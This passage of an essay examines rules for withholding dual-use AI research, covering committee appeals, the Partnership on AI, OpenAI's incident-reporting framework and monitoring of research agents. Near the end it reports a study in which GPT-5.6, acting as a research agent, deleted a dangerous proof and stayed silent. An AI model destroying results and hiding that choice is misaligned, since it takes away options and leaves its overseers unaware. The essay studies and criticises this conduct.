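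Suppose a university group that works on truthfulness sees the log and appeals. It doesn't know what the team found, so it can do little more than object that the restriction looks broad. At least two of the three people on the second committee must be new, and they have to learn the secret to judge the appeal, so each appeal adds at least two people who could leak it. That risk is acceptable once or twice, but a popular subject could attract many appeals.

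### Gaps in the procedure

The first line of the template was the hardest to fill in because Navaie wrote it with misuse in mind, and a developer that uses the method to train its next model for 15% less is using it as intended. A strict committee could refuse the restriction for lack of a threat model, and a lenient one could write "everyone" on that line and approve any restriction. The committee also doesn't have to estimate how long rediscovery would take, although the whole case for waiting depends on that estimate.

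The five parts also leave out what other people lose while the result stays private. The 120 in the table above came from the decision rule, not the template. A committee that fills in only what Navaie requires would have nothing to weigh against the harm of release. This is a strange omission in a code that otherwise favours openness so strongly. Three extra lines would fix most of this: the size of the capability gain and who gets it, the estimated time to rediscovery and the reasons for that estimate, and the safety benefit of publishing now.

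Another weakness is that Navaie uses the same ladder for dangerous information and for trade secrets. OpenAI's explanation for hiding o1's reasoning showed how hard it is for outsiders to separate safety motives from commercial ones. A company with a purely commercial reason for secrecy would struggle to complete an honest threat model, so the committee might catch it if the outside member is willing to say no.

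No organisation has a record of using the procedure. Navaie calls the code a well-specified proposal and says it is "not a validated intervention". Two small exercises support the wider argument. In the first, Navaie alone coded ten alignment papers and found no independent check of the main claim in any of them. With ten papers, a true rate as high as 28% would still be compatible with finding none:

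*z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) = 27.8%

where *z* is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. So the practice is probably uncommon, though ten papers can't show how uncommon.

In the second exercise, Navaie scored eight well-known papers 0, 1 or 2 on each of the eight principles. The papers included the 2017 paper on human preferences, the InstructGPT paper and *Constitutional AI*. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 20 of the 24 marks (83%). The four papers on RLHF averaged 0.75 for transparency and zero for structured accounts of uncertainty. The agreement between scorers shows that two people can apply the marking scheme similarly, but the exercise doesn't test the ladder, the committee or the appeal. A high mark for transparency also doesn't mean that publishing was wise, since by that standard the ideal version of the RLHF paper would have included all its code.

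Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory might not adopt the code voluntarily, because checking and documentation take time and competitors who skip them get ahead. Navaie suggests that conferences make the code a condition of acceptance, that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims, and that regulators write similar duties into their rules. Conferences could probably do a lot about the evidence behind published claims. They have much less influence over whether results are withheld, because a team that decides to keep its result secret doesn't submit a paper.

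### Earlier recommendations and a procedure in use

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, dealt with publication more broadly in its 2021 report *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommended that researchers discuss the likely consequences of their work in their papers, that research managers look for risks early in a project and praise staff who find them, and that conferences and journals give risky papers a separate review. Early review suits dual-use results because a manager who asks about capability before the experiments start can still limit how many people know, whereas Navaie's committee meets when the whole team already knows. But no review at the planning stage would have found the invented team's saving, which was a surprise.

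The Frontier Model Forum has proposed reporting tiers for safety evaluations in biology. Tiers suit these evaluations better than they suit alignment methods, because readers can learn whether a model passed without seeing the questions and answers, which might help someone build a weapon. A training method is harder to divide this way because the few sentences that teach readers how it works are usually also the dangerous ones.

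OpenAI already uses a written procedure, though for a different kind of information. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, covers cases in which the company's own models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, and was released with six of them. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to a track. OpenAI aims to publish within 6 business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, generally those involving other companies, take longer and have no fixed limit. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

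An alignment team could borrow the limit of 12 business days for its committee's first decision. Navaie sets a review date for a restriction but no deadline for that first decision, and the result is secret by default until the committee makes it. A right of appeal for staff would also be useful, since they are the only people who can object with full knowledge of what is in the paper. OpenAI's version protects people who want to disclose, but for dual-use results, someone who thinks a paper should wait needs the same protection before it comes out.

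The rest of the comparison is weaker. A company that reports its model's misbehaviour gives away little that helps a competitor, so OpenAI can favour disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters. Deadlines of this sort also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six incidents to the previous October, eleven months before anyone outside the company heard of it. The people who sort the cases all work for OpenAI, which would break Navaie's rules for important claims.

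### When an AI agent makes the discovery

All these procedures rely on a human author knowing what the team has found. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, too many for people to inspect by rerunning them all. A dual-use result may now exist for some time before any person knows about it, and an agent may make the first decision about releasing it.

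Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested what models do in that position. They gave four models the role of an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. The agent had to send a progress report to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that such reports often leak to the military. Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three ordinary ones from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). Each field had eight main findings, five of them dual-use. No prompt described a finding as dangerous, so the model had to work that out. One of the mathematical findings was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

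GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the result without reporting the finding. In one mathematics episode, it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, then read through some routine files and reported the ordinary results. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and when they did, they always reported it.

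Leaving the finding out is easy to defend on the facts the model had, because the decision rule would favour withholding almost anything when rediscovery would take longer than a lifetime and a hostile reader is likely. If both percentages refer to the same episodes, GPT-5.6 kept the result and stayed silent in about 36% of them. Deleting the result is harder to defend. An author who withholds a result can release it later, give it to someone trustworthy or use it to prepare a defence. For example, the US officials who knew of unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography could at least urge everyone to replace it. An agent that destroys the proof removes those options, and if it also says nothing, the people responsible for the research don't know there was a decision to make.

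The scenario is so extreme that little can be inferred from the percentages about ordinary research. The agent had no private channel, committee or colleague, and had good reason to think that anything it wrote would reach an army. Those conditions strongly favour silence. The discovery was only a line in a prompt, so no real proof would be lost if the agent kept silent, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Kezin and colleagues do show that models released within months of each other can differ sharply on the same question, so a laboratory that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change its disclosure policy.

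The obvious precaution is to keep the record out of the agent's reach. Chen and colleagues nearly did this, for other reasons. Before an agent could train anything, it had to write a short paper on its method, and the system froze that paper before any results came in. A monitor read the code, and a separate program did the scoring. An agent could still fail to mention what it had noticed, but it couldn't easily remove an approved method from the record.

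Their system checks only for losses of capability, so it would need an alarm for gains to catch dual-use results. This would add little work. With 150 methods and three capability tests, there are 450 comparisons for each fault. If the alarm sounds only when the two confidence intervals don't overlap, chance alone would set it off in about 0.3% of comparisons, which is one or two false alarms. A person could check those in an afternoon. The alarm should sound before an agent posts the method to the shared forum, since the other four agents would otherwise start building on it at once.
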